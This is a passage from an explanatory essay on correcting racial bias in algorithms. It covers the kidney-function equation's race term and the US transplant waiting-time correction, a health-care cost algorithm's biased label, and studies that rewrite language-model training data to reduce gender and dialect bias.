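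Suppose a Black patient and a White patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation without its race term gives 18 for both. The White patient qualifies. The race term raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so that patient would qualify only after their kidneys got worse and the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159).

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, required such equations for new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this requirement did nothing for Black patients already on the list, who might have joined it earlier under a different equation.

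A second rule took effect on 5 January 2023. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, a hospital looks for an old test in which a Black patient's estimate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or less without it. The patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to notify everyone on their lists and submit the corrections.

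Khazanchi and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 21,119 candidates on the list were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years (summarised by HCPLive). That is a large gain compared with the average wait of three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0).

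The study compared transplant rates before and after the rule, so something else at the same time could have contributed. But the increase was in transplants from deceased donors, whose kidneys go to patients partly based on waiting time. Transplants from living donors, which don't depend on the list in this way, did not change significantly. This makes the rule the most likely cause. The overall transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly, although the results are compatible with a small loss of up to 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings.

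*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received extra time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records that the rule required, and nine had died.

These written rules worked because they specified which part of the design to change. Hospitals had to use an equation without a race term, search for a particular kind of test result and correct a date, none of which required them to interpret "fairness". The new equation leaves out race, but the correction of waiting times applies only to Black patients, because the old equation had disadvantaged them.

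This precision was possible because the equation is a simple fitted formula with a handful of inputs, and anyone could read the number by which it multiplied a Black patient's result. Deleting race from the cost algorithm would not have helped, because race was never an input. A language model may use race, but it has no single number that a rule could require developers to delete. The nearest equivalent is editing the model's internal signals, which Karvonen and Marks tried on hiring decisions.

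### Rewriting a language model's training data

Developers can't fix a base model by choosing a better label, because its label is the next piece of text, but they can change the text itself. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, so a sentence about a woman who works as a nurse would get a copy about a man who works as a nurse. This made the training text about 59% longer.

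Extra text might affect a model whatever it contains, so the researchers also trained a version on the original text plus an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences. In the ordinary model, bias grew steadily during training. The balanced text clearly curbed this growth, while the duplicates reduced bias only slightly. The model trained on balanced text learned some features of language more slowly at first, but its performance nearly caught up with longer training. Repeating the balanced training with different random seeds gave similar results.

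This is good evidence that training data causes bias and that changing the data can reduce it, at least for gender and in small models. Race is harder to rebalance. English often marks gender with a few paired words, such as "he" and "she", but signals race through names, places, dialect and history. Swapping "Black" and "White" in a sentence about who had to sit at the back of a segregated bus would make the sentence false. More selective rewriting might help. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method that changes only chosen documents, such as swapping pronouns in texts that mention particular professions, but that experiment also concerned gender.

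*Aligning to What?* (2025) measured racial bias after rewriting data used in post-training. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo translate 74,806 samples from an Anthropic data set about helpful and harmless answers into African American English. They trained one model on the translations alone and another on a mixture of the translations and the originals. They tested both for covert bias in judgements about dialect. The training data was not about judging speakers, so the test also checked whether the change carried over to a new task.

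In one study, the biases from base training largely persisted after post-training, although the model trained only on translations shifted slightly more towards African American English than the one trained on a data mixture. The Llama 3 and Mistral models started with very different patterns of covert bias, and post-training changed neither pattern much.

Critics of guidelines can attribute this result to bias from the base training data, which the researchers hadn't changed. That is plausible, but if critics say that every failed repair missed the real cause, no result could count against their view. A fairer test would require naming the suspected cause in advance. The translations were also a rather indirect remedy, since a helpful answer in African American English doesn't teach a model that its speakers are intelligent or employable. Kondapally and colleagues got more reliable results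 by training a model to give two dialect versions of a tweet the same score, which targeted the judgement directly.

Cleaner data doesn't guarantee a less biased model either. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), researchers removed stereotypes from a data set and made it represent groups more evenly. The data improved by their measures, but the results were mixed when they used it to further train three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest benefit was in a test of gender stereotypes. A developer who reports only that a data set has become more balanced has therefore not shown that the model is less biased.

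### What a repair can leave behind

Correcting an algorithm usually leaves proxies for race in its data. The health-care algorithm's new labels were used with claims data that still carried information about race, but this did little harm to the extent that the labels reflected need. Removing every proxy may leave too little data to work with. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, warn that most data is biased, so researchers may have to choose between removing nearly all of it and keeping biased data.

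A repair can also make a system worse by another measure. Patients chosen by the algorithm trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the algorithm trained on cost, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer the one trained on cost. The new kidney equation gives slightly lower estimates than the old one for Black patients and slightly higher estimates for everyone else, so some patients who aren't Black will qualify for the waiting list a little later. If the average difference in creatinine between the two groups was unrelated to kidney function, removing the race term also makes the estimates less accurate on average for each group.

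Sometimes there is no good label to switch to. Doctors can check an estimate of kidney function by measuring it directly, but an employer can't check how a rejected applicant would have performed. Using supervisors' ratings as the label instead of hiring decisions may only replace one biased opinion with another, and Obermeyer and colleagues list both as labels affected by race and gender bias. Even in medicine, they write, there is "no single, precise way" to measure health.

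Outsiders can rarely look for the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found the one in the algorithm they studied because they had access to its inputs and objective. Without these, they say, researchers can only guess at the cause of a disparity. Faults are harder to find in language models because few developers publish all their training text, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. Wang and colleagues could count the examples that mention race in Olmo 3's data because it is public, but they could only suggest which ones had affected hiring decisions.

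Changing the data or the design also leaves in place the inequality that produced the biased data. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* criticises Obermeyer and colleagues for offering technical adjustments while largely ignoring the structural causes of the bias. As in the insurance example, a better label doesn't make ordinary care easier to get. It is still worth using, because the old label directed extra care away from people who were already getting too little.

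### Who decides which label is right?

Defenders of guidelines can accept all this evidence and still argue that repairing data needs a principle. Training reduces a model's errors in predicting a label, but it can't establish whether that label is the right one to predict. The original health-care algorithm had little racial bias as a predictor of cost but a lot as a predictor of need. Calling the algorithm biased and calling the new label a repair both depend on the principle that extra care should go to the sickest patients.

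The new index raises the same issue, because somebody had to decide how much weight to give health relative to cost. Obermeyer told Inverse that developers make many choices that "feel technical and small" but determine whether an algorithm is biased.

Removing race from the kidney equation left a similar choice. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) compared two new equations without race, one using creatinine alone and the other adding a second blood marker, cystatin C. The researchers, led by Ku, found that the equation with both markers still left racial differences in the waiting time that patients could build up before dialysis. Creatinine alone seemed likely to reduce those differences the most. A rule that requires only an equation without race permits both. Ku's earlier work suggested registering Black patients at a slightly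 higher level of kidney function than White patients, which might make access more equal but would bring race back into the decision.

Critics can reply that the cost algorithm's users already had the right principle, since its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. They lacked a check on whether cost measured need equally well for both races, and another sentence about fairness in a code of ethics would not have supplied one.

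I find this a good objection to general principles, but it does not defeat the argument for specific ones.

The decision also depends partly on facts. Kusner and Loftus point out that different causal explanations can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. For example, researchers can't use an ethical principle to find out whether Black patients spend less because they are healthier or because they struggle to get care. Once researchers know the reason, they need the principle to decide whether the difference in spending should affect who gets help.

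People in medicine are now trying to write guidance this detailed. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Runquist offers hospital leaders criteria for when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input, along with a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample contract clauses. These proposals assign specific decisions to specific people, which general codes of ethics rarely do, but their effect on racial bias still has to be measured.
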